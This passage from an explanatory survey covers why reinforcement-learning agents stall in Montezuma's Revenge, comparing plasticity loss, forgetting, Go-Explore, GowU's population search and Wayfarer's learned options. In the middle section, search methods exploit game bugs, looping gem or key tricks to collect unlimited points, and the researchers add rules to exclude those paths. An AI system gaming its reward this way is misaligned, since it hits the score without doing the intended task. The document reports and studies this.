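Regenerative regularisation penalises weights for moving away from their initial values. Over twenty runs, an unusually large number for this game, agents with these additions scored higher than ordinary RND agents.

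The additions help, but the result does not establish that they do so by restoring plasticity. Penalties on weights can improve learning in other ways, and keeping the weights near their starting values might also limit how much learning in one room overwrites what the agent learned in another. Juliani and Ash leave distinguishing ray interference from plasticity loss to future work.

The first remedy's published strength for this game, β = 10⁻⁸, also seems too small to matter much. A standard RND run of 1.97 billion frames contains about 480,000 updates, so the scaling would shrink the weights by only about half a per cent in total. Either the published value is wrong or small changes have surprisingly large effects on these agents.

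The researchers also looked for signs of plasticity loss in a small maze game. Networks with larger weights and more inactive units tended to learn less well, but the researchers say these correlations do not establish a cause. Gradient size alone did not correlate significantly with performance, although it did in some earlier work on value-based agents. They compare Montezuma's Revenge to a version of the maze game in which the agent keeps its old mazes and gets new ones. In that version, earlier training helped the agent somewhat on the mazes it trained on, but the agent did worse on unseen mazes.

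### Networks that almost never see a reward

Plasticity loss may matter more for plain Rainbow, which stalls near zero. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney tested whether agents lose the ability to fit new targets in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They saved copies of DQN, Rainbow and another DQN variant at intervals during training, then trained each copy to reproduce a random network's outputs on screens from the agent's replay buffer. In most games, later copies were modestly worse at this on average.

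They also measured how easily a network can tell states apart. The last hidden layer describes each screen by a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer computes action values from them. Lyle and colleagues put the features of n screens into a matrix Φ, one row per screen, and defined the feature rank as

feature rank = number of singular values of Φ/√n greater than 0.01

Feature rank is roughly the number of independent ways in which the features differ between screens. If every screen has the same features, the rank is at most 1, and the final layer cannot give a ladder and a ledge different values. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rank fell during training for several agents, and it fell furthest for QR-DQN, which predicts many points of the distribution of returns.

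Lyle and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model, in which a network has very many outputs and keeps its final weights fixed. If the agent never receives a reward, the features at training time t are

Φ(t) = exp(−t(I − γP)) Φ(0)

where P contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. All the features shrink towards zero, but at different speeds. With γ at 0.99, the part that is the same for every state halves in about 69 units of time. A pattern that one move completely scrambles halves in about 0.7. Many of the differences between states therefore disappear long before the features themselves do.

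To prevent this, the researchers developed Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), which adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to stay at 100 times their initial values. The extra outputs have nothing to do with the game, but the network can reproduce them only if its features continue to distinguish between screens. In Montezuma's Revenge, InFeR substantially raised the scores of both Rainbow and Double DQN, neither of which used an exploration bonus. Plain Double DQN scored nothing throughout training, but with InFeR it overtook plain Rainbow in the last 40 million frames.

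Lyle and colleagues conclude that poor exploration is not the only reason agents fail in this game. Their evidence is stronger than the fall in feature rank alone, because the score rose when they changed the network. Across games, Rainbow tends to score higher when its feature rank is higher, but finding rewards could itself raise the rank by giving the agent more to predict. Lyle and colleagues add that a high rank seems necessary for progress but is not enough.

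InFeR may still work partly by improving exploration. If a network represents every screen in the same way, the agent will choose the same action everywhere and is unlikely to find a key. Keeping the representations distinct will at least make its actions vary. Counting how often each agent picks up the first key before it has learned to do so would show whether InFeR helps agents find rewards or helps them learn from the few they find.

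### Telling interference from plasticity loss

Both explanations predict that a fresh network will do well if it trains only beyond the plateau, so the success of the agent restarted with random weights does not favour either. Their predictions differ for several other tests.

| Test on an agent stuck at 6,600 points | If interference is the cause | If plasticity loss is the cause |
|---|---|---|
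| Copy its network and train the copy only beyond the plateau | The copy learns | The copy learns poorly |
| Give it a fresh network, keep its replay buffer and continue from the first room | It stalls again at about the same score | It gets further, at least for a while |
| Rehearse the early rooms while it trains at the frontier | It gets further | It gains little |
| Track its success in the early rooms | Success dips when training shifts to the frontier | Success stays high while the frontier stays out of reach |

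The restart experiment included the first test, and the copied network learned. The timing is also evidence against plasticity loss as the main cause of the stall at 6,600, because plasticity loss usually builds up over time and Rainbow-CTS reached its plateau early in training. Still, forgetting and plasticity loss can make each other worse. An agent that repeatedly forgets and relearns a room keeps changing what its network has to fit, and this kind of training reduces plasticity.

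*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the second test, with a fresh network, to diagnose plasticity loss. Its resets greatly improved large networks with all their connections but did nothing for large networks with most connections removed, which had kept their ability to learn. No one seems to have published this test for Rainbow-CTS in Montezuma's Revenge.

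Recent work also suggests that plasticity loss can look like poor exploration. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), an agent explored a U-shaped maze without rewards, so its only goal was to reach places it was uncertain about, and those places changed as it learned. Regularly shifting the weights of its exploration networks towards new random values helped it keep exploring, and stronger shifts worked better. Rainbow-CTS has a similarly changing goal, because its bonus shrinks in familiar rooms.

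Exploration can also affect plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO agents that choose continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, with random variation of size σ. As the agent becomes more certain, σ shrinks. Under certain conditions, the gradients then grow at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the learning problem in proportion to 1/σ², which makes updates of a fixed size unstable. The formulas do not apply directly to a game with 18 separate actions, but they predict growing gradients, whereas Abbas and colleagues measured shrinking ones. The size of an agent's gradients is therefore not a reliable test for plasticity loss, and Grieco and colleagues say that researchers still do not agree on what causes this loss.

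## Search experiments that return to states already reached

Forgetting and plasticity loss happen inside a neural network, so neither can affect a program that explores without one. Researchers at Uber built such a program, Go-Explore, in 2018. It takes random actions, but it records the places it has reached and starts each new attempt from one of them. It finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in more than half of its runs, whereas agents with an exploration bonus rarely did.

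### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Go-Explore* that agents with an exploration bonus stall for two reasons. One is detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising place. Suppose an agent starts each game between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, using up the bonus there, then happens to turn east and explores the whole eastern maze. The rest of the western maze would still earn a bonus, but the route to it no longer does, and the agent's network may have forgotten that route.

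Forgetting is therefore one cause of detachment. A bonus that resets in every game, like the one in Never Give Up, replaces the used-up bonus but does not restore the forgotten route. A replay buffer could preserve the old experience, but Ecoffet and colleagues say that it would have to be large and that large buffers can make training unstable.

The other reason is derailment, in which the agent's own exploratory actions stop it from getting back to a promising place. Rainbow-CTS takes a random action in 1 per cent of its decisions, so it would get through a journey of 600 decisions without a random action in only 0.24 per cent of games. Most random actions do no lasting harm, but if one in ten ruined the attempt, the agent would still fail about 45 per cent of the time. Making random actions rarer would make the return more reliable, but the agent would then explore less after arriving.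 Go-Explore avoids this trade-off by returning without random actions and exploring only once it arrives.

### How Go-Explore searches

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has met. Storing every distinct screen would take too much memory, so it sorts them into cells. It turns each screen grey, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and keeps only eight shades. Screens that look identical after this treatment share a cell. For each cell, the archive holds the best path found so far and a saved state of the emulator. The search repeats four steps:

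1. Choose a cell at random, favouring those that the program has seldom visited or that recently led to new ones.
2. Return to the cell by restoring its saved state.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that Joe keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the program has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the stored path.

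The search can progress without scoring points, because the program saves each new cell whether or not it brings a reward. The bottom of the first ladder and the raised platform are separate cells, so the program can cover the 70-decision route to the first key in short segments.

After 1.2 billion frames, 57 of 100 runs had finished the first level, and the average run had visited 35 rooms. Access to the emulator alone doesn't explain these results, because UCT, a classical planning method, scores 0 in this game even when it can plan inside the emulator.

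Ecoffet and colleagues did not measure derailment directly in Montezuma's Revenge. Their best evidence for it comes from a later experiment in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), in which a simulated robot arm has to put an object on a shelf. They trained a PPO agent with a bonus for visiting rarely visited cells, using the same cells as Go-Explore. After a billion frames, the PPO agent had never earned the reward and could not reliably grasp the object, while Go-Explore found successful paths to all four shelves within 20 million frames. They attribute the difference to derailment, but slow learning could explain part of it, because the PPO agent also had to learn a policy while Go-Explore only had to find a path.

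### Training a policy backwards from the end

A path from the archive is a list of actions, and it soon fails under sticky actions, which randomly delay the agent's inputs. Go-Explore therefore has another phase that trains a network to play well despite these delays. This phase uses the backward algorithm from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*.

Salimans and Chen recorded one game that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The agent starts training near the end of the recording, perhaps one jump away from a key. Once at least 20 per cent of its attempts score at least as many points as the recorded player did from there, the starting point moves slightly earlier. This continues until the agent starts in the first room. The agent learns from game points and does not imitate the recorded actions.

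Salimans and Chen use a toy problem, the blind cliff walk, to show why it helps to start the agent near the reward. The agent must make N correct choices in a row, each between two actions, to reach the only reward, and any mistake sends it back to the start. If it always starts from the beginning, it needs on the order of 2ᴺ random steps to find the reward. If it starts one step from the end, it learns the last choice almost at once, and the starting point can then be moved back one step at a time. Each choice takes on the order of N steps to learn, so the total grows with N². For 20 choices, that is roughly 400 steps instead of a million.

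Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge after about 50 billion frames of training. They found that learning from such a long recording required a much larger network than is usual for Atari games. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs, so they could not repeat it to check how reliable the method was. With sticky actions, the agent averaged only about 10,000 points, which suggests that it depended heavily on staying close to familiar situations.

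Moving the starting point back gradually may also limit forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues' agent got worse at Room 7 while it was not reaching that room. In the backward algorithm, the agent starts slightly before the part it has already learned, so it keeps reaching and practising that part.

When Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions to this training, only 40 per cent of their attempts with a single recorded path succeeded, whereas all five attempts that used ten paths from different searches did. The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points and finished the first level in 99.8 per cent of test games. One of the five also finished the second level every time.

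### Adding knowledge of the game

Go-Explore does much better with cells designed for this game. Ecoffet and colleagues defined each cell by Joe's position, the room, the level and the rooms where he found the keys he is carrying. They extracted this information from the screen with hand-written rules. On average, the search finished the first level after 57.6 million frames, compared with 640 million for the successful runs without game knowledge.

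Recording the keys probably helps with the problem that held back the RND agents, which spent keys that Joe needed later. If two paths lead to the same spot, one with two keys and one with none, they belong to different cells, so the archive keeps both. If cells are defined by shrunken screens instead, both paths may fall into the same cell. The path that spent its keys on doors has more points, so it would then replace the path that saved them.

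The trained policies averaged 666,474 points. The recordings they learned from ended with the third level, but the policies finished 49.7 levels on average because every later level is nearly identical to the third. In the revised version, which *Nature* published in 2021, the average score rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Without game knowledge, the average was 43,791, almost unchanged from 2019.

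A longer time limit also raises these scores. Ecoffet and colleagues let each game run for up to 400,000 frames, nearly four times the common limit of 108,000. The extra time adds a lot to the score of a policy that can repeat the third level almost indefinitely, but it is not the reason Go-Explore gets past rooms where other agents stall.

### The dispute over resets

When Uber announced Go-Explore in November 2018, it reported over 35,000 points without game knowledge, more than three times the previous best. Irpan responded the same day in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* (2018), calling the headlines "eye-popping" but noting that the results were controversial. Uber later added a section about randomness to its announcement.

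The dispute was about whether Go-Explore had solved the same problem as other agents. Most of them faced some randomness throughout training and could reach a distant room only by playing their way there. Go-Explore restored saved states and searched a game in which the same actions always had the same result. The tests in the announcement also randomized only the idle moves at the start of the game, a weaker check of the final policies than sticky actions.

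In their 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions to their tests and limited their claims. They proposed separate benchmarks for problems that involve randomness only when the finished policy is tested and problems that also involve it during training. They argued that researchers who train robots usually start in a simulator and have no reason to avoid saving its state if this produces a better robot.

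They also described a case where a deterministic search would mislead. Suppose an agent has to cross a busy road and can either run between the cars or take a bridge. If the cars always move in the same way, the search will find a precisely timed dash that is shorter than the bridge route. No policy can repeat that dash reliably when the traffic varies, so the later training fails.

Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore that does not use resets. They trained a network to travel to a chosen cell by following the sequence of cells that had led there before. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches along the way and 3 for the last. It then explores by taking random actions or by giving its network new cells to aim for. It averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions throughout. Aiming for cells led to about four times as many discoveries as random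 actions, because the network could reuse skills such as crossing an obstacle.

This result shows that remembering places and returning to them works without saved states, which settles part of the dispute. However, the version without resets used the cells with game knowledge, so its score is not comparable with 43,791. The network also received the next cell as an input, including its room and level. This may have helped it distinguish similar-looking rooms, which would itself reduce interference.

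### GowU's population search

Mhammedi and Cohan dropped a different condition. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), restores saved states but searches with sticky actions. In place of an archive, it has a population of 128 particles, each of which is a copy of the game at some point of play. The particles form four groups of 32, and each group goes through the following cycle:

1. Every particle picks a random action and plays it for 5 to 15 steps, with a 20 per cent chance at each step of drawing another random action. It stops as soon as it scores, so that a later mistake cannot cost it the points.
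2. A particle that loses a life is dead, and the program replaces it with a copy of the group's leader. The leader is the living particle with the highest score. If several are tied, it is the one whose screen is least familiar, as measured by RND error.
3. If the whole group has died, each particle goes back to a state that the program saved one to three rounds earlier.
4. After 10 to 20 rounds, every particle in the group becomes a copy of the leader.
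5. Before the next cycle, any group whose best score is below the best in the whole population moves to the state of the overall leader.

Suppose three living particles have 400, 400 and 100 points, with RND errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The program ranks particles by score and uses novelty only to break ties, so the particle with 400 points and an error of 0.5 leads. The particle with 100 points ranks last, even though its screen is the least familiar. Most moves in this game earn no points, so ties are common and novelty often determines which particle leads.

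Mhammedi and Cohan use a simple example to show why copying survivors helps. A path has D forks, and at each one a branch leads on while the other leads into a trap. Inside a trap, two-thirds of all moves are fatal. A lone random player chooses correctly at every fork with probability 2⁻ᴰ. In a population, let x be the fraction of particles on the right path. All of these survive the next move, though half of them enter a trap. Of the particles already in traps, one-third survive. The total fraction of survivors is

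x + (1 − x)/3 = (1 + 2x)/3

Copying survivors at random brings the population back to full size, so the new fraction on the right path is

x′ = (x/2) / ((1 + 2x)/3) = 3x / (2 + 4x)

The average share of particles on the right path falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.32 as forks are added, then levels off at 0.25 however many more there are.

The example depends on wrong turns being fatal. If the traps were harmless, x would halve at every fork. Montezuma's Revenge has many harmless wrong turns, such as waiting on a ladder or going back to an old room, and the RND error helps with these by favouring particles in unfamiliar places. When Mhammedi and Cohan instead chose leaders at random from the survivors, the search failed to finish the first level. They conclude that novelty is essential. But this variant, as they describe it, also ignored the score, so the loss of novelty may not be the only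 cause.

In 100 runs of 400 million frames, the best path from each run scored 98,249 points on average. The average was already 48,444 after 100 million frames, half the length of a standard training run. After 2 billion frames of search without game knowledge, the revised Go-Explore averaged 24,758 points, although that average includes only scores at the end of a game.

### A bug in the middle room

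Putting the score first makes GowU vulnerable to any trick that earns unlimited points. Mhammedi and Cohan found one in the room with the torch and a rolling skull. If Joe jumps left from the rope on the right and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, he loses the key and gains points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so he can fetch it and repeat the trick forever. A particle that did this would keep the lead, and the population would stay on the same level.

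To block it, they added a check that runs whenever a particle scores. The program compares a small patch of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room. If they match, it looks for sudden movement near the rope in the last four frames. If it finds any, it marks the particle as dead, and the usual replacement removes it.

In 51 of Go-Explore's 57 successful searches without game knowledge, the highest score came from exploiting a bug that lets the player character, Joe, stay in the treasure room at the end of a level and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those paths before training. They describe their results as free of domain-specific knowledge, which is not quite right, because someone had to recognise the bug and write a rule against it. However, the rule only excludes the exploit and does not guide the search.

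Mhammedi and Cohan discarded games that exploited the treasure-room bug when they scored their trained policies, but they do not mention checking for the middle-room bug. The recordings they trained on did not include that bug, though a policy could in principle have discovered it during training.

### From GowU's paths to a policy

For each training run, Mhammedi and Cohan took ten paths from ten different searches and split each path into up to ten segments, each ending at a reward. They trained one network on all the segments at once with the backward algorithm, so one game might start just before the first key while another starts several rooms later. Each segment's starting point moves back when at least 20 per cent of recent attempts succeed, and forward again when fewer do.

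The starting point keeps moving back past the beginning of its segment until it reaches the start of the game. The agent finishes a segment only when it can reach that segment's final reward from the first room in 95 per cent of attempts, so it has to learn to join the segments together as well as play each one.

The ten training runs, each averaged over five random seeds, produced policies with a mean score of 196,312 points, and the run averages ranged from 130,501 to 263,111. Some of the best policies learned to go back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key reappeared, which was sometimes faster than collecting keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan treat this as a legitimate feature of the game, since some levels require the first room's key more than once.

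| Method | Game knowledge in the search | Restores saved states | Sticky actions during the search | Average score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore, 2019 | No | Yes | No | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | 666,474 |
| Go-Explore, revised | No | Yes | No | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, revised | Yes | Yes | No | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore with a learned return | Yes | No | Yes | 97,728 |
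| GowU, 2026 | Only the rule against the bug | Yes | Yes | 196,312 |

Every method in the table uses game knowledge, saved states, or both. It is still unknown whether remembering states and returning to them would work as well for an agent that has neither.

### Searching enclosed regions first

In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) tested whether Go-Explore would search faster if it chose better cells to return to. Carlson added one bonus to its rule for choosing cells, which makes the program return more often to cells around gaps in its map, such as an unvisited room whose neighbours it has all visited. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program entered such a room sooner with the bonus than without it in five of six cases.

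Rooms rarely became surrounded in this way, so the bonus made no clear difference to the score. Over 50 paired runs of 60 million frames, the median was 27,500 points with the bonus and 30,000 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. A variant that also favoured cells near doors or cells where the agent held a key did better, with a median of 36,000 against 31,400 over 200 pairs. Carlson attributes most of that gain to favouring doors and keys.

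Without the bonus, Go-Explore, using cells with game knowledge, reached all 24 rooms of the first level in 62 per cent of runs. The successful runs took a median of about 42 million frames, roughly a fifth of the training that Rainbow-CTS had when it failed to get beyond 6,600 points.

### Implications for the two stalls

Random actions are enough to get through the game from well-chosen starting points, so no single room seems to need much skill. Plain Rainbow stalls on the way to the first key, where a search can save partial progress. The searches suggest that Rainbow-CTS stalls at 6,600 points because it has difficulty getting back to the frontier, which fits the success of the Memento restart. The agent may fail to return because it has forgotten the route or because random actions disrupt the journey. The searches cannot distinguish between these causes, because restoring a saved state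 avoids both.

The trained policies are more informative about interference. Ecoffet and colleagues used one network with separate outputs for actions and values, while Mhammedi and Cohan used a separate network for each. Neither group divided the game's stages among networks. A single policy network can therefore learn to play far beyond 6,600 points. This is stronger evidence than the RND agents' scores that interference sets no fixed limit at that point.

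The varied starting points may have helped, because the network keeps practicing every segment and has little time to forget any of them. GowU's training is therefore close to the single-network control that the Memento experiment lacked.

Training length alone does not explain the high scores. Burda and colleagues trained a PPO agent with an RND bonus for 16 billion frames, always starting from the first room, and it averaged 10,070 points. Mhammedi and Cohan also used PPO, with the same discount factor of 0.999 for game points, and trained for 15 to 20 billion frames. Their agent averaged almost 20 times as many points. The recorded paths and varied starting points are the most likely reason, but their agent also had a different network and an extra input, the screen from the last time it scored. That screen can indicate the agent's progress when it returns to a room. Training Rainbow-CTS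 from varied starting points, with nothing else changed, would be a cleaner test.

With GowU, finding a path also took fewer frames than learning to follow it reliably. Each search took 400 million frames, so the ten searches behind a policy took 4 billion, while training the policy took 15 to 20 billion. With Go-Explore in 2019, training took 4.35 billion frames, which is more than the 1.2 billion for one search but less than the 12 billion for ten. Training needs so many frames partly because a policy has to make a dangerous jump in nearly every game, whereas a search has to survive it only once and can then save the state on the other side.

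## Agents that learn multi-step skills

An agent that restores a saved state skips the journey to its frontier. It could instead learn parts of that journey as skills, such as climbing down a ladder or crossing a room by rope. Researchers call such a skill an option. It consists of a policy, which picks the joystick actions, and a rule for when to stop. The agent can choose an option just as it chooses a single action.

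Longer steps should make exploration easier. Suppose an agent has ten options that last five decisions each, in addition to the 18 single actions. If those options happen to cover the 70-decision route to the first key, the agent needs only 14 choices, and the number of possible sequences falls from about 10⁸⁸ to about 10²⁰. Options could also speed up credit assignment, the process of working out which earlier choices led to a reward. With one-step updates, the key's value spreads back one decision at a time. If each option counted as one step, the value would pass back over only 14 steps instead of 70. An option learned in one room might also work in the next, so the agent would not have to learn every stage from scratch.

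These benefits depend on having suitable options. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write that it is still unclear what good structure is or which problems it helps with.

### Goals supplied by the designers

In 2016, DQN scored 0 in this game, but an agent with two levels of decision-making learned to take the key and open a door. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it h-DQN. One network, the meta-controller, picks a goal, and another, the controller, picks joystick actions until Joe reaches the goal or the game ends. The controller earns a reward for reaching the goal, while the meta-controller learns from game points:

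Q₂(s, g) = average of (points scored while pursuing g + γ · max Q₂(s′, g′))

Here s′ is the state in which the controller stops, and the maximum is over the next goals g′. The discount γ applies once per goal, however many decisions the goal takes. With γ at 0.99, points four goals away keep 96 per cent of their value, even if reaching them takes 70 decisions.

The designers supplied the goals by building an object detector that picked out the game's key, doors and ladders. The program marked the object chosen as the goal on the controller's input. The controller first practised for about 2.3 million steps on randomly chosen goals. Both networks then trained together for another 2 million steps, after which the agent scored around 400 points per game, the value of the key and one door.

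The result suggests that the first room is not hard to learn once an agent has nearby goals to practise on, but it offers little evidence about how an agent could find such goals. Kulkarni and colleagues say that solving the whole game would also require automatic discovery of objects, a short-term memory and a way to interrupt an option.

Ten years later, some researchers still supply much of this knowledge. The agent in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plays only the first room, where it can score at most 400 points. Its designers chose the five facts it plans with: whether Joe is at each of three ladders, whether he is at the right door, and whether he has the key. In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026), Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues give their agent a list of objects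 instead of the screen. They also select the rooms and put the goals in order of difficulty by hand.

### Early attempts to discover options

An agent can also find goals in its own experience. The agent in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found 11 subgoals in the first room by detecting unusual experiences and grouping locations. In *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017), some of the options discovered from raw screens ended at places that Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen as goals. Those options looked only one step ahead, though, and the researchers studied their behaviour but did not use them to raise the score.

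A higher score does not always mean that the options helped. In *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues rewarded an agent for changing particular features inside its own network, and a meta-controller chose which feature. The agent matched the best score of an earlier two-level agent with less than a fifth of the experience. Six months later, they reported that an ordinary agent with the same kind of extra reward, but no meta-controller, did about as well. They concluded that the rewards had mainly helped the network learn useful features.

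The direct predecessor of the most successful recent agent used options only to explore. In *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, Klissarov and Machado (2023) added options to Rainbow, so that the agent could explore by following a whole option instead of taking one random action. It reached 2,500 points within a few million steps, though RND scored higher after much longer training. The Rainbow agent did not learn how valuable each option was, which the researchers left to future work.

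### How Wayfarer finds its options

Lintunen and Machado addressed that problem with Wayfarer, an agent they published in October 2026. It has no exploration bonus and plays a single copy of the game. Three networks learn at the same time: one represents how the game's situations are connected, one learns the options, and the main network chooses what to do.

The first network is based on the graph Laplacian. Imagine a map with a point for every state and a line between any two states that can follow each other, weighted by how readily they do. The matrix W holds these weights, the diagonal matrix D holds each state's total weight, and the Laplacian is

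L = D − W

An eigenvector of L assigns a number to each state. The useful ones change as little as possible between strongly connected states, so most of their change falls where connections are weak. For any vector u of such numbers,

uᵀLu = Σ w(s, s′) · (u(s) − u(s′))²

where the sum covers each connected pair once. Making this small, for a u of fixed length, means avoiding large differences across heavy lines. The smoothest solution gives every state the same number, which is of no use, so the agent discards it.

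In an example with two rooms of two positions each, moving within a room has weight 1 and going through the door between them has weight 0.1. The next-smoothest eigenvector gives the four positions the values −0.52, −0.47, 0.47 and 0.52. A step within either room changes the value by only 0.05, while going through the door changes it by 0.95. An agent rewarded for raising this value will learn to go through the door without being told what a door is.

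Montezuma's Revenge has far too many screens for such a matrix, so a neural network estimates the eigenvectors from pairs of screens that occur close together in play. On a continuous range of states they are called eigenfunctions. Wayfarer estimates six, discards the constant one, and learns two options from each of the other five. One earns a reward when the eigenfunction uᵢ rises and the other when it falls:

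reward = uᵢ(three decisions later) − uᵢ(now), or the same with the opposite sign

A slow change on the screen may have nothing to do with the agent. In Freeway, the smoothest eigenfunction at first followed the two slowest cars, which the agent cannot influence. Lintunen and Machado therefore also train the network to predict, from two screens some steps apart, the action the agent took after the earlier one. With this addition, the eigenfunction followed the chicken's height on the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the representation responds most to things such as keys, doors, skulls and laser gates.

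### How it chooses between options and actions

The main network estimates the future points from each of the 18 actions and ten options, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. The network combines Rainbow's components, including noisy networks, with IQN's method of predicting a range of returns. It compresses its value estimates with a function close to a square root instead of clipping rewards, so a 300-point door still counts for more than a 100-point key.

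Once chosen, an option has a 20 per cent chance of ending at each step, so it lasts five steps on average. If it runs for five steps, the replay buffer stores the first as a choice of the option and the other four as single actions. The main network can therefore learn to reproduce a useful route without the option. This matters because the options keep changing as the agent sees more of the game, so an option that once led to a ladder may later lead elsewhere.

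The main network's targets always cover three decisions, even if an option runs for ten, so a single update carries value no further back than in Rainbow. This means the network does not use the shortcut for credit assignment described earlier, and any speed-up has to come from options taking the agent along more direct routes.

### Scores on the ten hardest games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games chosen for difficult exploration or long delays before rewards, with 200 million frames and five runs per game. Besides Rainbow and IQN, they compared it with DreamerV3, an agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, then trains its policy on imagined sequences of about 15 decisions.

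The scores for Montezuma's Revenge are below. With five runs, the interquartile mean is the average of the middle three.

| Agent | Median | Interquartile mean | Mean | Copies of the game | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1 | No |
| IQN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| DreamerV3 | 2,524 | 1,998 | 1,829 | 16 | Yes |
| Wayfarer | 5,108 | 4,327 | 4,187 | 1 | Yes |

Only Wayfarer's median, 5,108, is above the human reference of 4,753. The middle three of its five runs averaged 4,327, so the two lowest runs cannot have scored more than about 2,764 each. They may have stopped at the plateau near 2,500 points, where several earlier agents also stopped.

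A learned model of the game does not seem to help here. Hafner and colleagues reported 1,852 points for DreamerV3, 2,368 for an ordinary PPO agent with the same number of frames, and 0 for MuZero, which plans with a learned model. DreamerV3 has no bonus for novelty, and its model can learn about a room only after the agent has visited it.

The agents in the table did not all play under the same rules, and Rainbow and IQN also received a signal when they lost a life. A more serious gap is that the table includes no agent with an exploration bonus. One such agent, Rainbow-CTS, averaged about 5,000 points in the 2019 comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues, somewhat more than Wayfarer's mean, with the same number of frames and similar rules. Its bonus was tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, whereas Wayfarer used the same settings for all ten games. Even so, these scores give no reason to think that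 options get further than a bonus.

Wayfarer's results in other games were mixed. Its median score was 40,468 in Private Eye, where Rainbow scored 100, and 1,625 in Venture, where Rainbow scored 0. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, it scored less than a third as much as Rainbow, and in Skiing it did worse than random play. In Pitfall!, some of Wayfarer's options had learned to cross a deadly puddle, jump over holes and travel underground, but no agent scored above zero, so an option can evidently take the player a long way without earning points.

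### What the options contribute

To isolate the effect of the options, Lintunen and Machado removed parts of Wayfarer and trained each version for 100 million frames, with three runs per game. Across the ten games, the full agent's median human-normalized score was 2.51 times that of the version without options. Its interquartile mean was 1.44 times as high, and its mean 1.21 times. Learning the representation without the action-prediction task also lowered the scores, as did replacing noisy networks with epsilon-greedy action selection.

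The evidence that options speed up credit assignment is weaker. One version of the agent used options only for exploration and learned no values for them. It did worse overall than the full agent, but it also used epsilon-greedy choice, so the missing option values may not explain the whole gap. Its results differed only slightly from those of a version that used epsilon-greedy choice and did learn option values. In the games that are hardest to explore, it was competitive with the full agent.

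Exploration is therefore the more likely source of the gain in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, D'Oro and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of another two-level agent, in the dungeon game NetHack, also came from exploration and not from long-term reasoning. However, in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, Kotamreddy and Machado (2025) found that options sped up credit assignment in small grid worlds when supplied in advance. When the agent had to discover the options during training, the options could bias its experience so strongly that it learned less well.

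Wayfarer's options can carry over to new rooms. Lintunen and Machado took a copy of the agent after 200,000 decisions, when it had seen only the first room, and placed it in rooms it had never visited. One option moved Joe right and down ladders in the next room, as it had in the first. Another moved him left along ropes, and in a further room it also used a pole that looks like a rope. Both avoided skulls. The researchers selected these two examples and call them anecdotal, so they show that transfer can happen but not how often. They still help balance the evidence of interference, because learning in one room helped in another.

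Some of the demonstrations make the options look longer than they are in play. In Private Eye, one option took the agent to a gun about 600 decisions away, but the researchers had switched off random stopping for the demonstration. During training, only about 1 per cent of options last more than 20 decisions, so the agent would have to keep choosing the same option to get there.

The agent also relies on its options less as it learns. For one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers sorted the screens in the replay buffer by room at intervals during the first 100 million frames, and counted how often the main network would pick an option in each room. A network choosing evenly among the 18 actions and ten options would pick an option 36 per cent of the time. Soon after the agent found a new room, the share of options there rose above this level, and later it fell as single actions replaced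 them. This fits the researchers' account, in which options first get the agent across a room and the main network then learns a finer version of the route. It does not show that the agent would have learned those rooms more slowly without options.

### Wayfarer's own plateau

Wayfarer gets past the stall near zero, but it typically scores below the 6,600 points where Rainbow-CTS stops, so the main experiment cannot show whether options would help an agent get past that score. Lintunen and Machado noticed that their agent can stop improving early, and they suspect a form of plasticity loss.

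The suspected cause is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable. After rescaling, only the direction of a set of weights matters, not its length. The weights tend to grow during training, and a change of 0.01 turns a set of length 10 only about a tenth as far as a set of length 1. The network therefore learns more and more slowly, although its nominal learning rate stays the same.

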